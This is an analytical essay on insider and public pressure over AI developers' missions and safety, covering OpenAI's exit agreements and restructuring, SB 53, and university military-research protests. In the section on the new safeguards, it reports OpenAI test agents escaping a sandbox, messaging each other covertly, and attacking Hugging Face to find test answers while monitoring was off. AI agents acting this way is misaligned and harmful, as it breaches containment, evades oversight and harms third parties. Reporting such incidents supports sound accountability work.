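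Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. His comments on an online forum helped alert outsiders. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement's terms in detail.

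Altman apologised the next day. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents signed by Altman and other executives, which cast doubt on his claim. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

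This counts as a change in contract terms on the scale of concessions, although the contracts were with staff rather than customers. The change seems to have lasted. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a court brief in Musk's case against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

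OpenAI dropped the agreements quickly after spending months refusing the safety team's requests for computing power, probably mainly because dropping the agreements meant giving up less. OpenAI said it had never used its power to cancel equity, so it lost little by renouncing it. Chips were scarce, and the company couldn't use any that went to the Superalignment team for its products or other research.

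Keeping the agreements would also have hurt OpenAI. They threatened the savings of every employee with shares, including people with no interest in safety, and a recruit who read the news might have wondered whether the shares were worth having. The computing shortage, by contrast, directly affected about 25 people. Reporters could print the agreements and check whether OpenAI had withdrawn them, but outsiders had no way to measure the team's share of the chips.

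The agreements had probably also helped to hide the shortage. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity. Kahn's article appeared four days after Piper's, too late to help the team, which no longer existed.

A charity controlled OpenAI throughout, so its legal form can't explain why one demand succeeded and the other failed. The directors still had a duty to put the mission first, and safety was central to that mission, but there is no public sign that they intervened to get the team its computing power. Campbell testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience.

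### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and other critics next tried to win similar protection for staff across the industry. On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focused on illegal conduct, while many of AI's risks were not yet regulated.

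They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Current and former employees could discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

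OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which confirmed that employees could report to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to let staff report violations of that policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in future contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Neither company accepted the fourth principle, which would have let employees decide when to publish company secrets.

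The letter may have had little influence on Anthropic's decision to drop non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, three days before the letter appeared. That timing suggests Anthropic was reacting to the scandal over OpenAI's agreements, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign may have led to the change at Anthropic, where he had never worked.

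## Can insiders hold a developer to its stated mission?

"A Right to Warn" asked AI companies for new promises, and some of the signers also tried to hold OpenAI to an old one, its stated purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can work largely on its own and do most paid jobs better than people.

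A mission statement can help insiders in several ways. If it creates a legal duty, someone can go to court to enforce it. Even if it doesn't, it gives staff a text they have all accepted, so engineers who disagree about politics can still sign the same petition. Leaders who have often repeated the mission in public may also be embarrassed when critics show that the organization has stopped following it.

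OpenAI's critics have used its stated mission to put pressure on it. When the nonprofit created its for-profit arm in 2019, every employee and investor had to sign an agreement that the principles in OpenAI's Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Staff who thought managers were ignoring the Charter could quote a promise that the managers had signed too. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that nonprofit control, capped profits and an independent board would keep OpenAI focused on its mission. Critics could cite that testimony when the company proposed to end nonprofit control in December 2024.

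People can accept the same mission statement and still disagree about what it requires. In November 2023, the directors who dismissed Altman and the executives who wanted him back both appealed to OpenAI's mission. A company can also rewrite principles that have no legal force, as Google did with its AI Principles.

### Who can go to court over a mission?

Employees usually can't sue a developer for departing from its mission statement. Even if the developer is a charity, the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing its mission. Courts can be strict when someone entitled to sue does so. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's supreme court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter about OpenAI, points out that an action that clearly threatens those goals is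 beyond the charity's legal powers.

Former employees can still support someone else's case, as twelve did by submitting a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request to submit it for them. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. They weren't parties to the case, so they couldn't demand documents or ask for a remedy of their own.

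A public benefit corporation's mission is harder to enforce than a charity's. Only shareholders above the 2% or $2 million threshold can sue to enforce it. Not For Private Gain (2025) noted in a second letter, in May 2025, that there had been no reported cases of such a suit since Delaware passed its law more than a decade earlier. Investors with that much stock also tend to want higher returns, so they are more likely to complain that a company has spent too much on its mission than too little.

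The charity in charge of the PBC can dismiss directors who favour profit, but the law gives their replacements the same duty to balance profit against the mission, and they might make the same decision. The campaigners therefore wanted OpenAI to state in the new company's certificate of incorporation, which binds its directors, that the mission takes priority over profit.

### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

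In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control, receive shares and spend its money on fields such as health care, education and science.

Several other protections were at risk. OpenAI had capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. It had also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit. In its Charter, it had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

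OpenAI's main argument for the plan was that it needed more money than its structure could attract. Rivals could offer investors and recruits ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had the right to take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed. OpenAI had also argued since 2018 that it couldn't do much about AGI's effects on society unless its research was at the forefront. If that's true, even a charity with strong legal duties can't carry out its mission without the money to pay for chips.

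The plan's opponents wanted different things. A coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups mainly wanted the charity to get a fair price for what it gave up. Not For Private Gain replied that no price would be enough, because control of a leading AI company served the mission better than money could. Its letter compares the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The signatories also pointed out that OpenAI's directors could already consider investors' interests when doing so helped the mission, so the plan would only add the freedom to consider them when it didn't.

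More than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI told Goldman that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. The campaigners replied that none of the former employees who signed worked there.

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the campaigners published their letter, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. But SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed". Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. They accepted that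 those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the newsletter Obsolete reported in *OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power*.

Not For Private Gain had listed six safeguards in OpenAI's old structure. By its count, the May plan abolished one of them, the profit caps, and left the other five in doubt. So OpenAI's concessions at that stage were little more than changes in wording.

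The attorneys general of the two states that had to approve the restructuring got more. Bonta's office spent about a year and a half investigating and negotiating, according to its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged users to kill themselves, the two attorneys general told the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". They could not have used that argument against Google or Anthropic. On 28 October they announced that they would not oppose the restructuring, in return for 20 concessions.

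This table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures:

| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can dismiss them and can halt a model's release |
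| Oversight by attorneys general | Of the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Not promised | Yes, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and help a rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept in the Charter but not in the certificate of incorporation |
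| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19%, with no caps | 26%, plus more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years; no caps |

Suppose testers find that an OpenAI model helps novices attack power grids, and postponing it would cost $500 million in sales. Under the old structure, the directors had to put the mission first when deciding whether to postpone it. The December 2024 plan would have let them weigh the lost sales, but today they must ignore them. Now suppose they are deciding whether to lobby against a safety law that would cost the company the same amount. The mission still came first under the old structure, but today they can probably consider the $500 million, because the agreement doesn't clearly treat lobbying as a safety decision.

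The nonprofit receives the extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises enough within 15 years, so its directors have a financial reason to prefer speed. They aren't allowed to consider this in safety decisions, but Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias them anyway.

It is unclear how much of this insiders achieved. Bonta's investigation began before the April letters, and the attorneys general might have demanded concessions without them. But several final terms match what the campaigners had asked for. The certificate now puts the mission first in safety decisions, and the company had to adopt the Charter, which a Delaware official called "one of the key concessions". The campaigners probably influenced what the attorneys general asked for. Records of the negotiations would show whether officials had thought of these terms before the campaigners asked for them.

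The attorneys general could have blocked a deal on which billions of dollars depended, a power no group of employees has. This is the clearest case of charity law making moral pressure on an AI developer more effective. Still, the outcome was a compromise that left the public with less than it had before. Obsolete argues that the law should have required OpenAI to prove that restructuring would serve its mission, and that politics got in the way. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI executives had suggested to The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way. Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

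### How the new safeguards have worked

The Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays, and Kolter testified that it had also held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether an ordinary company's safety staff would have asked for the same delays.

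In July 2026 the new structure faced a harder test. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in a sandbox, which is an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026) pieced together much of the sequence from OpenAI's reports and the press:

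- **May:** Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed but didn't understand what it meant.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.
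- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They stole credentials and copied private code.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. Only afterwards did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role.

Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models it uses internally, but it admitted that the software that monitors agents' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

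OpenAI's staff made a series of safety decisions before the attack, and only the mission is supposed to count in such decisions. Nobody has shown that they continued the tests for commercial reasons, and they may simply have misjudged the danger. It isn't public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The committee's strongest power is to halt a release, but these models did their damage before their release. The SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but part-time directors can't stop a test that nobody tells them about. OpenAI's earlier board complained of a similar problem, saying that Altman kept information from it.

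Legal form doesn't seem to protect a developer from such accidents. Models from Anthropic, a PBC with no parent charity, and Meta, an ordinary corporation, also accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Not For Private Gain describes those incidents as less serious and attributes them to a contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests.

The nonprofit has few people with the time or independence to supervise the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the restructuring, and most of the known hires work on grants or general operations. By September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a description that omits its most important remaining power.

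One of the 20 concessions required the nonprofit to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, doesn't serve on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on keeping language models in line with human intentions. The *OpenAI Report Card* campaigners called this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. They also suspect that OpenAI made the appointment to improve its image after the Hugging Face attack. Even so, critics of OpenAI's safety record now have a sympathetic expert on the board with a right to ask for information, though it's too early to know what he can change.

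Two directors who joined both boards in July run Nubank and BNY, which are large customers of OpenAI. In its September review, Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI might be breaking three of the concessions: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the promise of resources for the nonprofit and the requirement for an independent majority. The group opposed the restructuring and had to rely on public information, so its review identifies possible violations but doesn't prove them.

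OpenAI could answer some of those questions in the yearly report on its mission that the attorneys general required. It had not published the first one by September 2026, and there is no clear sign that it has since. The restructuring's first anniversary was on 28 October.

On 16 November Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. He also accuses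 OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The 2025 agreement requires senior executives to be available to meet his staff at least every three months, but those meetings evidently didn't give him what he wanted.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards.

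The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could also use against a company with no affiliated charity. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe only $400,000 in total. Bonta's other demands could matter far more, because he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the violations.

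### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Musk had donated to the nonprofit and argued that its leaders had misused the money. His lawsuit tested whether a private person could defend a charity's mission when the attorneys general had chosen to compromise. Before the restructuring, the judge indicated that she could block it if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the case, which is often the hardest thing for a donor to prove.

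The case did not undo the restructuring. In September 2026, four months after Kolter testified, the Foundation still held its special shares in the PBC and OpenAI was planning to sell stock to the public. Bonta named both organisations as defendants two months later.

The trial did give other critics useful information. Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit both came from their testimony. Court documents showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI. A committee of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation into his dealings, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them. A lawsuit over a developer's mission can therefore help campaigners even if it doesn't stop the conduct it challenges. But few former employees could afford such a case, and Musk owned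 a competitor, xAI, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned Musk nearly twenty times in their May 2025 letter to Bonta, although Not For Private Gain said it had taken no money from him or any other competitor.

### Missions inside DeepMind and Anthropic

The founders of DeepMind tried to protect their mission from inside an ordinary corporation. After Google bought the laboratory in 2014, they spent years negotiating for more independence. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that Hassabis had informed his staff.

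DeepMind's founders had about as much power as insiders get, since they ran the laboratory and Google badly wanted to keep its researchers. But Google owned DeepMind outright, and no public official had the right to enforce the founders' wishes. DeepMind also depended on its owner's money. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff later did, but no other company had publicly offered to take the whole laboratory.

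In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the laboratory more closely to its products.

Anthropic's founders set up protections for its mission before outside investors had much power. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are more independent of the company than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors, but they have less direct control. They choose most of Anthropic's directors but can't veto individual decisions, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. If the trustees think the directors have betrayed the mission, their main remedy is to elect different ones, who will have the same duty to balance the mission against profit.

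In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, one of its best known on safety, in February 2026. It now expects to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That same week, it refused the Pentagon's terms, so its leaders were willing to risk a great deal for one set of limits while they loosened another.

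Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to regulate. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them.

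Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the extra reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that competition is the main reason a company would be tempted to keep going when it ought to stop, so a promise that lapses when competitors press ahead is weakest when people most need it. Anthropic could reply that it made the original promise partly to persuade others to follow, and that too few did.

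Insiders had no obvious legal way to stop the change. The previous version of the policy required Anthropic's board to consult the trust before changing it, but not to get the trustees' consent. There is no public sign that the trustees objected. Shareholders would have struggled to sue because the directors could plausibly argue that the new policy served the mission better.

DeepMind and Anthropic never faced an attorney general with power over a charity, and neither ended up with the arrangement its mission had seemed to require. OpenAI did face one, and it kept part of its old structure. This fits the idea that charity law helps hold a developer to its mission, but the three disputes were about different things. DeepMind's founders wanted a new form of independence, Anthropic's own leaders wanted to change a policy, and OpenAI needed official permission for a deal.

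### When a safety policy becomes enforceable

California has made some safety promises enforceable for both nonprofit and commercial developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The nonprofits Ai2 and LawZero are far too small to have these duties.

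The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. Employees can't enforce the framework themselves, but the law protects some of them from retaliation if they report dangers. An insider who notices a breach can report it to the attorney general and cite the published framework. Charity law never gave insiders at Google or Meta that legal route.

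SB 53 gives developers a lot of freedom to choose what they promise. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. For example, the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment.

It may also encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers the new document narrower and weaker:

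| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The difference matters because the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released. If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the older policy, insiders can embarrass it but may not be able to show a breach of SB 53. Bonta may still be able to use such a promise. He argues in his November complaint that OpenAI misled the public by describing safeguards it didn't apply, and that argument doesn't depend on which document contained the promise.

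Critics had already accused OpenAI of breaking the California law SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI disputed the accusation. After the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Audits would especially help insiders, who could take their concerns to someone with access to the company's records before an accident made those concerns public.

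## How have universities and charities responded to protest over AI and military research?

Universities show how a nonprofit with no investors to satisfy responds to protest more clearly than OpenAI does, because OpenAI's history mixes a charity with a company. The best documented cases are the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, private universities where students and professors campaigned against weapons research during the Vietnam War. Each university gave up a large laboratory, but both laboratories kept working for the military.

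### How MIT gave up its missile laboratory

The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s. At the height of the Apollo programme more than 2,000 people worked there, half of them on NASA contracts. The laboratory designed the guidance systems that steered astronauts to the Moon and the ones that steered the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The protesters asked whether researchers should help to aim weapons, as Google's staff later did over Project Maven, although the laboratory's work was automatic control rather than AI in today's sense.

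*Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998) describes the protest from the laboratory's side. The Science Action Coordinating Committee objected above all to the Poseidon missile, which could deliver several warheads at once, because it thought the missile would speed up the arms race. The committee held a one-day research stoppage on 4 March 1969. Sympathetic professors persuaded the administration to endorse the day as an occasion for reflection, and the history website Bunk argues that this took away much of its force as a strike.

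In April the group asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, to suspend all weapons research. He refused and appointed a panel of students, professors and laboratory staff under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's business school. After 20 formal meetings, the panel recommended that MIT keep its laboratories, balance their military work with other research, reduce secrecy and set up a committee to advise on cutting weapons work.

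MIT's executive committee went beyond this new procedure and ruled out new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", while allowing more general research with military uses. Draper stepped down as director in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), though he told The New York Times that MIT had fired him. He said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" In November, 375 protesters blocked an entrance to the laboratory for three hours before several hundred police officers dispersed them.

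Johnson gave the laboratory a year to show that it could comply with the new policy. The laboratory was preparing to design the guidance system for the Navy's next missile, Trident I, and staff considered this contract vital to their future. A new review panel, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", held up the proposal. On 20 May 1970 Johnson announced that the laboratory's work did not fit the policy and that MIT would give up the laboratory. MIT kept its other big defence laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reported the explanation of MIT's vice-president for research, Albert Hill, that Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware".

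Hill then led the separation, which took three years. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) lists the aims that the laboratory's new board set for it. The result had to be acceptable to the laboratory's staff and research sponsors, spare MIT a potentially critical financial loss, and come reasonably quickly. Reducing weapons work was not one of the aims. Hill's team considered selling the laboratory to its employees or to a large defence contractor, but settled on an independent nonprofit, partly because sponsors trusted advice from an organisation that would not profit from it.

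The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory became independent of MIT on 1 July 1973, with a retired Air Force general as its president. It kept all its government contracts. Morgan and his co-authors count the separation as a gain, because the laboratory could now make decisions without going through MIT's hierarchy and charge a fee on its contracts to build up reserves. It also no longer had to submit its proposals to the "Morals Committee", the review that the protesters had won and that had delayed a missile contract.

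The Trident I missile entered service in 1979 with Draper's guidance system. Wiltshire found in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that a third of the laboratory's directors still had ties to MIT, and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the past year. Local residents were protesting outside every Monday. Draper says that every ballistic missile the Navy has deployed on submarines has used its engineers' guidance systems, and that it now has a $2.2 billion contract to support the current Trident and begin work on the next version. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced another $453.9 million for Trident guidance (ExchangeMonitor, *Navy awards $454 million D5 contract mod to Draper Lab*, 2025). Draper's account of its missile work matches the Pentagon's contracts, though a company history might exaggerate how well things turned out.

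The protests almost certainly caused the separation. Before 1969, MIT had shown no sign of wanting to lose the laboratory, and some of its officials tried to reverse the decision because they feared it would hurt MIT's finances and reputation. The Boston Globe (1971) reported that MIT would have to replace the $5 million a year the laboratory contributed to its general overheads. For comparison, the campus received about $50 million a year in federal research support. Google gave up far less, relative to its size, when it dropped Maven.

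This is some evidence that a university will accept a larger loss than a company on principle. But MIT kept the more valuable laboratory, Lincoln. The Globe put the two laboratories' combined funding at $120 million a year, and the Draper Laboratory spent $46 million in 1970–71, which leaves roughly $74 million for Lincoln.

MIT's concession has lasted more than 50 years, while Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven. This is partly because Google could withdraw its pledge by editing a web page, whereas MIT would have had to take back an organisation with its own board, buildings and contracts.

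### How Stanford sold its research institute

Stanford's trustees set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 as a nonprofit to do contract research. It became one of the first important centres of AI. From 1966 its researchers built Shakey, the first mobile robot that could reason about its own actions. *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* (Nilsson, 1984) describes how a small group interested in "learning machines" grew into a centre with a worldwide reputation.

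Military contracts brought in about 64% of SRI's revenue by 1965. This figure is calculated from Leslie (1993), *The Cold War and American Science*, which reports that 82% of revenue came from government contracts and that 78% of that share was military. Some of the contracts concerned chemical weapons and the surveillance of insurgents in Thailand. From 1965, student and community groups published details of this research in underground newspapers, apparently with help from people inside SRI.

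Stanford's administration responded by forming a committee of professors and students. Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself, on terms that would ban chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI instead and turn it towards socially useful work. They argued that a sale, with or without restrictions, would avoid the most important question.

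In April 1969, students occupied an electronics laboratory on Stanford's campus for nine days and used its print shop to publish what they learned about its work. Frederick Terman, who had built up engineering at Stanford, had argued earlier in the dispute that academic freedom includes a professor's freedom to take classified contracts, but on 24 April the academic senate effectively banned classified research from the campus. The ban did not apply to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

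The trustees voted on 13 May to separate SRI from Stanford. They imposed no restrictions, expressing only a hope that it would do more for society. They said that restrictions would cripple a first-rate research organisation and that merging it with the university would go against the strong wishes of its staff. A poll had found little sympathy among SRI's employees for limits on their contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. The decision was roughly what the staff wanted, and it gave the protesters less than the committee had proposed.

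The break cost SRI 1% of its revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have paid $580,000 a year for 43 years. But its revenue grew, and Woodward, in *SRI International, Inc*, puts it at $163 million by 1981 and finds no lasting harm from the break. SRI stayed a nonprofit and kept doing classified work, including studies of radar.

Even the ban on classified research mostly moved the work elsewhere. One campus laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff went to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Six others started their own businesses.

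When Stanford's dean of engineering wrote to alumni to explain the protests, hundreds replied, most of them urging him to be tougher with the students. Kenneth Pitzer, the university's president, resigned in June 1970, which Leslie blames on conservatives who threatened to withhold donations. Although a nonprofit has no shareholders, its donors can resist a campaign as shareholders would.

### What KAIST promised about autonomous weapons

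The dispute at KAIST, a leading South Korean public university, was directly about AI. On 20 February 2018, KAIST and Hanwha Systems, an arms company, opened a joint research centre on AI and national defence. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, which could find and destroy targets without human control.

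Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised a boycott of KAIST. On 4 April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries declared that they would not visit the university, host its staff or work with it on research until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for this promise privately and had not received it, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*.

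KAIST replied within hours. Its president, Shin Sung-chul, said he was saddened by the threat and that the university had no intention of building such weapons. He said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and a system for training pilots, and that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that the researchers called off the boycott on 9 April.

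Publicity seems to have made the difference, since the private request had failed and the public one worked the same day. The researchers got the limited pledge they had asked for. Shin did not promise to close the centre, end the partnership with Hanwha or stay out of military AI, and he did not define "meaningful human control". A drone that picks its own targets and waits for an officer to press a button might satisfy the pledge, even if the officer has two seconds to decide. KAIST maintained that it had never planned to build the weapons the pledge ruled out, so the pledge counts as a change of words on the scale of concessions.

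KAIST's military work expanded over the following years:

- **May 2018:** Six weeks after the boycott ended, KAIST signed a cooperation agreement with the South Korean navy, according to a timeline published by KAIST. It had signed one with the army in March.
- **2019:** It opened a centre for cooperation with the army on AI. It also won a seven-year project to host a "Future Defense" AI research centre, and two of its professors won a defence project on groups of unmanned machines, as KAIST announced.
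- **2021:** Hanwha promised 10 billion won (about $9 million) for a space research centre at the university.
- **2023:** The army opened a research centre of its own at KAIST. KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023) described it as the first South Korean military organisation inside a civilian university or research institute.

Chen reports in *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* that Hanwha Systems also joined two other companies in setting up a centre for AI and electronic warfare on the KAIST campus. None of these announcements mentions a weapon that would break the pledge. But they give partners and broad topics, and outsiders would need to see the projects themselves to know whether a person stays in control. The boycotters had not asked for inspections or reports.

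### Do staff win more at nonprofits?

At MIT and Stanford, the people who did the disputed work mostly opposed the protests, which came from students and professors in other parts of the university. This is almost the reverse of Google, where engineers objected to a contract their managers had signed. It also helps to explain why both universities chose to separate from their laboratories. If MIT had forced its laboratory to stop working on missiles, many of the engineers might have left for defence companies. Draper had warned that people would leave if there was no money for civilian projects. Separation let the engineers keep their jobs, so MIT did not have to fear a mass departure.

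Staff at these two nonprofits had a lot of power, but they used it to protect military work. People choose employers partly for the work they do, and an engineer who objects to missiles is unlikely to apply to a missile laboratory. A charity's duty to its purpose doesn't help critics there either. Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023) includes a message in which its chief executive says "National security is our mission". Directors who turned down Trident on ethical grounds would have trouble showing that they were being faithful to that mission.

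Staff at other nonprofits have won large concessions over who leads them. OpenAI's employees forced its nonprofit board to take back Sam Altman in 2023. In February 2016 Lila Tretikov, head of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, announced her resignation after months of protest by staff and volunteers. They objected to her leadership and to secrecy about a search project that had a $250,000 grant from another foundation. The foundation lost several experienced employees over the dispute before she left. But changing leaders doesn't require a charity to give up a major source of income, so neither revolt shows what would happen if staff demanded that.

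Charities that build AI today are unlikely to see a fight over a military contract. Ai2, LawZero and EleutherAI (a research group that began as an online community of volunteers) are tiny compared with Google or OpenAI, and they depend mainly on grants and gifts rather than large customers. Many of their researchers could earn more at a company, so those who stay probably agree with the organisation's aims. A small group can also settle disagreements in a meeting instead of through an open letter.

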